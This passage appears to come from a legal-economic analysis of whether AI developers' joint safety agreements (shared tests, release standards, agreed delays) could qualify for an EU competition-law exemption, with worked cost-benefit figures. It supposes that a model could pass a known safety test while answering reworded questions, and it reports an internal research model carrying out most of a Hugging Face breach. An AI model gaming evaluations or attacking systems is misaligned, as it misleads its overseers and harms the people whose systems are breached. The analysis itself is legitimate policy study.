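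This fits the Treaty's wording well, because an agreement must contribute to "promoting" progress and a developer that repairs a model to pass a test has done something positive. It also distinguishes a fixed cap from the conditional limits that Altman and Brockman proposed.

The release standard will not automatically redirect effort towards safety, because a developer can spend money on passing the test instead of making the model safe. During the years of the emissions cartel, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. An AI model could similarly learn to refuse the questions in a known test but answer them when they are worded differently. Outside testers who change the test without warning would make this harder.

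A common test could also become a ceiling if developers privately understood that nobody would do more than pass it, as the carmakers did. The parties should therefore state that each can apply stricter rules, and keep their plans for doing so confidential. A developer that relies on this reply could support it with figures on the parties' spending on safeguards before and after the standard took effect.

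### Whether competition already produces safety

All these replies assume that competition makes AI more dangerous. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, appears to believe the opposite, at least in part. According to Law360, she said at Fordham University's annual competition conference on 17 September 2026 that competition in AI mitigates risk. In the extract of the speech published by the Commission, she called antitrust enforcement the "first line of defence" in keeping markets open and said she wanted to stop large technology companies from extending their past dominance into AI.

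Ribera does not seem to think competition is enough. Three days earlier, *Teresa Ribera considera "absolutamente preocupantes" los avisos de los gigantes* (Vélez, 2026) reported that she found the AI companies' warnings "absolutely worrying" and favoured regulation. Her concern about concentration predates Amodei's essay. MLex (2026) quotes her as saying in June that economic, technological and informational power was gathering in "the very same few hands". Her remarks support public rules combined with open markets, and are hard to reconcile with a private agreement to slow down.

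Von der Leyen's call for pacing the day before the Fordham speech may be consistent with this. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, which is cooperation between governments. Ribera had also told a conference in Berlin in March that "parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs", which is close to the constitutional argument for the narrow reading.

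Competition can improve safety. A business that fears leaks of its data can switch to a developer with better security. Rivals have a reason to expose each other's faults, and if several developers supply the market, a fault in one model does not affect everyone. The Commission relied on a similar belief in the emissions case, where it treated cleaning emissions beyond the legal minimum as something carmakers could have competed on.

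Harris School of Public Policy's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence*, however, reports that competition can make this race less safe. This is consistent with the examples above, because the effect of competition on safety depends largely on who would be harmed. Customers reward a developer for protecting them from data leaks, but few would pay more for a model because it refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Competition therefore probably produces too little of the safety that matters most to a claim about catastrophic risk.

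Ribera's objection is still a reason for an authority to ask, for each danger, what the agreement would achieve that competition would not. The developers could answer more easily for pathogens than for prompt injection, because customers already have good reason to care about prompt injection.

### The European firms' suspicion of the leaders

Other companies question the motives behind calls for a slowdown. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, report that the French developer Mistral accused "some incumbents" of using the moment to consolidate their market position by pushing for regulation that favours them. Raphael Auphan of the Swiss software company Proton called the American proposals "totally self-serving". The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, also saw self-interest in those in the lead making everyone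 behind them slow down.

These critics have interests of their own, and their complaint does not apply to every kind of delay. If only the leaders agree to a fixed cap, companies behind them can catch up, so Mistral might benefit, but if every developer slows its rate of improvement equally, the leaders keep their lead. The complaint is strongest where the limits also bind smaller companies, through regulation or pressure from customers and cloud providers. Ben Brooks of the German developer Black Forest Labs raised this problem when he warned that arbitrary thresholds would chill open innovation at or near the frontier.

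If leading developers agree to a delay but outsiders remain free to overtake them, the delay may not reduce the risk for long. An agreement that prevents outsiders from overtaking them, however, protects the leaders' position and could fail the fourth condition by eliminating competition. A release standard has a milder version of this problem, since a small company may struggle to afford the test.

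Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI in Darmstadt, objected that a handful of companies would decide what counts as dangerous, choose the inspectors and ask for an exemption from competition law, as Loeve and colleagues report. An independent test would address much of this objection while keeping the release standard. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face rejected a slowdown but supported Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside AI companies.

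American officials share the suspicion. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. According to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration regards their request as an attempt to keep competitors out. This suspicion makes an authority unlikely to accept the developers' word that a delay would reduce risk, although it does not show that the delay would fail to do so.

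### The American refusal to weigh safety

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court refused to consider a safety defence for a restriction on competition. A professional body had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would encourage cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a court could not ask whether competition was bad for safety. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, because so many products can cause serious harm.

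The judgment still influences the debate about AI. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November panel thought the judgment arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and feared that accepting safety would lead to arguments for many other social goals. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most of the panel opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance.

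A European court could not simply adopt the Supreme Court's reasoning, because the US statute has no equivalent of Article 101(3). That provision requires authorities to consider whether an agreement's benefits justify its restrictions, so the EU Treaty accepts that restricting competition is sometimes worthwhile. But the narrow reading of Article 101(3) can lead to much the same result as the Supreme Court's reasoning if it excludes safety benefits for people outside the market.

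In *API*, by contrast, the Court of Justice treated the Italian hauliers' safety aim as relevant and objected only to the means. A safety argument that was not open to the engineers may therefore succeed for AI developers in Europe, provided that their agreement addresses the danger directly. The engineers hoped that higher fees would lead to better work and so to safer buildings, and an agreement to delay development in the hope of future safeguards is just as indirect.

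The Supreme Court's concern about the number of dangerous products also applies in Europe. Developers could answer it by proposing a separate test for each catastrophic danger they rely on, such as help with pathogens.

### How the three agreements rank

The joint testing agreement is the easiest to defend. It leaves every developer free to improve and release its models, so Article 101(1)(b) hardly affects it if the developers do not share their launch plans. It also produces knowledge that counts as technical progress in the ordinary sense. Neither Ribera's remarks about competition nor Mistral's complaint about incumbents gives an authority much reason to object to it.

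The release standard has the second-strongest claim to be technical progress, and its claim depends more on its design. The standard limits technical development when it keeps a capable model off the market, but it also gives developers a reason to build safeguards. The claim is good if independent testers set a demanding minimum, any developer can take the test at a reasonable cost, and each party is free to exceed the minimum. Without those features, the standard could resemble the emissions cartel or protect the companies that wrote it.

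An agreed delay has the weakest claim to count as technical progress, but the claim's strength depends on the form of the delay. A conditional limit that any developer can pass by proving its safeguards work has nearly as strong a claim as the release standard. A fixed cap could count as technical progress only by comparison with the world after an accident, and few developers could supply the evidence for that comparison today. Developers would face less legal risk if they jointly asked legislators for such a cap, just as the carmakers faced less risk when they prepared a common position on emissions laws.

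## Writing out the claim: a worked example with numbers

In *Superleague*, the Court asked for "quantifiable" gains, so developers who claim the exemption should expect to support their claim with figures. Suppose four developers adopt the release standard and an authority asks them to justify it. The figures in this example are invented unless a source is named.

### Three totals for one agreement

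By sharing one set of tests, the developers save €120 million a year on duplicated work. Their models also cause fewer ordinary incidents, such as leaked files, which saves customers €150 million a year. Finally, the standard makes a catastrophe that would cost €300 billion less likely, reducing its probability from 1% to 0.8% a year. The yearly value of that reduction is the fall in probability multiplied by the loss:

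0.002 × €300 billion = €600 million

Customers would bear a fifth of the loss, so their share of this gain is €120 million.

The standard also weakens competition, which costs customers €500 million a year. Customers have to wait for models that failed the test, and the developers feel less pressure to cut prices. If the four developers sell €10 billion of services a year, this harm is equivalent to a 5% price increase.

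The developers can set none of the averted catastrophic harm against that cost under the narrow reading, and all of it under the wide reading. Under an intermediate view, based on the Commission's 2023 rules for collective benefits, they can count only the customers' share.

| Yearly gain | Narrow reading | Intermediate view | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated testing saved | €120m | €120m | €120m |
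| Fewer ordinary incidents | €150m | €150m | €150m |
| Catastrophe made less likely | €0 | €120m | €600m |
| **Total** | **€270m** | **€390m** | **€870m** |
| Total minus the €500m cost | −€230m | −€110m | +€370m |

Only on the wide reading do the gains exceed the cost.

The developers could also calculate how far the probability must fall for the agreement to break even. Leaving the catastrophe aside, the agreement is €230 million short. On the intermediate view, customers' share of the loss is €60 billion, so the probability must fall by about 0.38 percentage points, from 1% to 0.62%. On the wide reading, a fall of about 0.08 points is enough. On the narrow reading, even removing the risk completely would not be enough.

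Presenting the claim this way is probably better than giving a single estimate. Experts who can't agree whether the standard reduces the risk by 0.2 percentage points may still agree that it removes at least a twelfth of a 1% risk, or that it could not remove more than a third.

### What the first condition decides

The first condition determines which gains the developers may count. Those gains are weighed against customers' losses under the second condition, which requires a fair share for consumers. On the narrow reading, the release standard meets the first condition because €270 million of ordinary efficiency gains is enough, but it fails the second because customers lose more than they gain.

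The second condition can also reduce the totals in the table. The Commission compares the harm to customers with what customers receive. The developers may keep most of the €120 million, since testing is largely a fixed cost. If they keep all of it, customers receive €150 million on the narrow reading and €270 million on the intermediate view. The break-even fall on the intermediate view then increases to about 0.58 points.

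The wide reading of the first condition may not be enough either, because the Commission counts only customers' share of the benefit under the second condition. An authority could therefore accept the whole €600 million as an efficiency gain and still weigh only €120 million of it. To use the full €870 million, the developers also need the more generous interpretation of *CECED*, under which a large enough benefit to society makes up for a loss to buyers.

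### Where a loss figure might come from

The €300 billion is invented, but it is consistent with Amodei's estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage from a botnet. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that Amodei also expects the damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

If the probability of catastrophe falls by 0.2 points, the release standard breaks even on the wide reading when the catastrophe would cost €115 billion, and on the intermediate view when it would cost €575 billion. Amodei's phrase "hundreds of billions" therefore supports the claim on the wide reading, but is too vague to decide it on the intermediate view.

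An authority would also ask how he reached the figure, especially since he runs a company that might rely on it. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that the CEO gave few details of how the attack would happen. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that nobody had shown how it would get from concept to reality. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that a swarm needs models and computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices.

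Other specialists were more worried. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already cause "many billions in damage", and that compromising a few widely used software providers would be enough for a global impact. Developers would do better to base their claim on this kind of attack, because they could estimate its cost from earlier failures at such providers. Reducing the risk of a smaller loss can also be worth as much if that loss is more likely. Reducing the yearly probability of a €30 billion attack from 10% to 8% is worth €600 million, the same as in the example.

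The fall in probability is harder to support than the loss, but the developers could calculate it from several estimates. Suppose that half of the 1% risk comes from models that the four developers would release, and that the test leads them to remove 40% of that half. The fall is then 1% × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 percentage points. An authority can challenge each number separately, and the developers can support the 40% with trials in which outsiders check whether the test finds faults that the outsiders already know about.

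The Hugging Face breach shows why the first of these estimates matters. According to Franzen, an internal research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards carried out most of the breach. A release standard would not have prevented it, because OpenAI had not released that model. The developers cannot claim to reduce this part of the risk unless the standard also covers internal use.

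### Pricing damage and deaths

The simplest method for a botnet is avoided damage cost, in which the developers add up the repair bills, lost sales and other expenses the attack would cause. The Commission did something similar in *CECED* when it put a price on each tonne of pollution.

Deaths need a different method, and governments usually use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. According to the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, researchers estimate this value from surveys or from real choices, such as taking a riskier job for higher pay. If 100,000 people would each pay $84 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $8.4 million to prevent one death on average.

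The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, a chapter of the same report, recommends the same figure for the EU. The figure is in 2022 dollars and equals about €8 million at that year's exchange rate. At this value, a €300 billion catastrophe corresponds to about 37,500 deaths if there is no other damage.

The OECD advises analysts to update the value for inflation and income growth, discount future benefits to their present value, and test how far the result depends on their assumptions. The OECD's 2012 recommended value for the EU, for example, is only $5.1 million in 2022 dollars. With that value, 37,500 deaths would cost about €180 billion, and the total gain on the wide reading would fall from €870 million to about €630 million. The release standard would still pass, but by a much smaller margin.

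Developers could also use the willingness-to-pay surveys that the European Commission accepts for sustainability agreements. If ten million subscribers would each pay €12 a year for a model that had passed the test, the benefit would be worth €120 million a year. The Commission wants survey questions to account for what respondents know and how they expect others to behave. Few subscribers know how likely an AI catastrophe is, and some might pay only if every other developer's model also had to pass.

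Whatever subscribers would pay out of concern for other people could count even on the narrow reading, as a form of product quality.

### Gains that do not belong in the sum

Double counting is the easiest mistake to make. Customers' €120 million share of the averted catastrophe is already part of the €600 million, so adding both would wrongly raise the total on the wide reading to €990 million. A survey can cause the same problem in a way that is harder to spot. If subscribers say they would pay €12 for a safer model, some of that may be for their own protection, which the developers have already counted as fewer incidents or as customers' share of the averted harm.

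The value of a statistical life already reflects what people expect to enjoy and consume during the rest of their lives, so the developers should not add the full lost earnings of the people who would die. They may add hospital and treatment costs, but the OECD warns against counting the same harm once as illness and again as death.

Developers must also leave out of the claim any safety gains that the AI Act already requires. If complying with Article 55 would produce half of the fall in risk from 1% to 0.8%, the gain from the averted catastrophe is €300 million, and the total on the wide reading drops to €570 million.

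The European Commission accepts that firms may need an agreement to reach a legally required goal at lower cost, provided that the law leaves them room to make one. If the AI Act leaves that room, the developers can still claim the €120 million they save by sharing tests that each of them would otherwise have to run alone, but not the safety those tests would have produced anyway.

The same applies to what each firm would do on its own. Suppose half of the remaining fall in risk would happen without the agreement, because developers would hold back a failing model under their own policies. The gain from the averted catastrophe then falls to €150 million and the total on the wide reading to €420 million, which is less than the cost of weaker competition. But that cost should fall as well, because customers would have waited for those models anyway. The developers therefore have to measure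 both the gains and the harm against the same assumptions about what would happen without the agreement. An authority should be suspicious if they use their own safety policies to show that the standard does customers little harm, but ignore those policies when calculating how much risk it removes.

### When one vast loss swamps the sum

The methods for pricing harm stop working when the possible loss is human extinction. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, illustrates the problem. The plaintiffs feared that this particle accelerator could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. If that loss is treated as infinite, the expected loss is zero at a probability of zero but infinite at a probability of one in a trillion. Either probability reasonably expresses the physicists' conclusion that there was no significant risk.

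Even with a finite value for extinction, the result still depends heavily on guesses. Richard Posner, an American judge, valued human extinction at $600 trillion when he assessed another accelerator. He assumed $50,000 per life, multiplied it by six billion people, and doubled the result to allow for future generations. He concluded that the accelerator would cause a net loss of $100 million. *The Black Hole Case* replaces two of his guesses with others that are no less plausible, and the loss becomes a gain of about $1 billion. At the more usual value of $5 million per life, extinction would cost $30 quadrillion even without counting future people.

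Posner's $600 trillion figure would make the release standard absurdly easy to meet. If a dollar is treated as equal to a euro, the developers could close the €230 million gap on the wide reading by reducing the probability of extinction by about one in 2.6 million. Nobody could measure such a small change, so almost any agreement could pass, including a price-fixing cartel that promised to spend a little of its profits on safety.

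The intermediate view would not prevent this, because even if customers bear only a fifth of the loss, a fall of about one in 520,000 is enough. The narrow reading does prevent it, but only by ignoring all harm to outsiders, even harm that the developers could estimate reasonably well.

The value of a statistical life is also a poor guide to extinction because it comes from small, everyday risks. Posner recognised that the compensation people demand for a risk does not rise in proportion to it, and that someone facing an even chance of death might refuse any sum. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who wants the best outcome for society would give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction. Even on one of the lowest risk estimates among AI experts, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year.

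Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, keeps the sum more manageable by counting only people already alive and considering how much each amount of spending would reduce the risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing the risk is justified, but the best amount can be zero where the risk is low and the available measures don't work well.

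Jones's results support spending heavily on measures that work, but they are not evidence that a particular release test works. The developers should first calculate their claimed benefit using a limited loss, such as €300 billion, and describe the danger of extinction separately. If the agreement passes only when they include extinction, the result depends on a probability that nobody can check.

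### The same exercise for an agreed delay

Now suppose that the four developers agree to slow the growth of their models' capabilities for a year. They save nothing on duplicated testing, and their savings from training fewer models don't count because they come from offering customers less. They use some of the time to improve safeguards, which saves customers €50 million in losses from ordinary incidents. The probability of the €300 billion catastrophe falls from 1% to 0.6%, twice the reduction under the release standard. This reduction is worth €1.2 billion, of which €240 million goes to customers. But every subscriber waits for better models, so the cost is much higher, at €3 billion.

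| | Narrow reading | Intermediate view | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | €50m | €290m | €1.25bn |
| Fall in probability needed to match the €3bn cost | No fall is enough | 4.9 points, more than the whole risk | 0.98 points, almost the whole risk |

The delay fails on all three views, although a larger loss from the catastrophe could change this. If the delay lowers the probability by 0.4 percentage points, it breaks even on the wide view when the catastrophe would cost about €740 billion, which is still "hundreds of billions", and on the intermediate view when it would cost about €3.7 trillion.

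These figures hold only if the delay prevents some catastrophes rather than just postponing them. If it only moves a 1% chance of the €300 billion loss from this year to next, the gain is the benefit of suffering the loss a year later. At a discount rate of 3%, that is about €90 million instead of €1.2 billion.

The developers must also show that all four would keep the agreement. Felstead (2026) discusses Anthropic's suggestion of a verifiable coordinated pause, which US antitrust law might prevent. Without verification, one developer could secretly continue training. If that halved the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, the resulting gain would drop to €600 million, while the other three developers' customers would still be waiting for better models.
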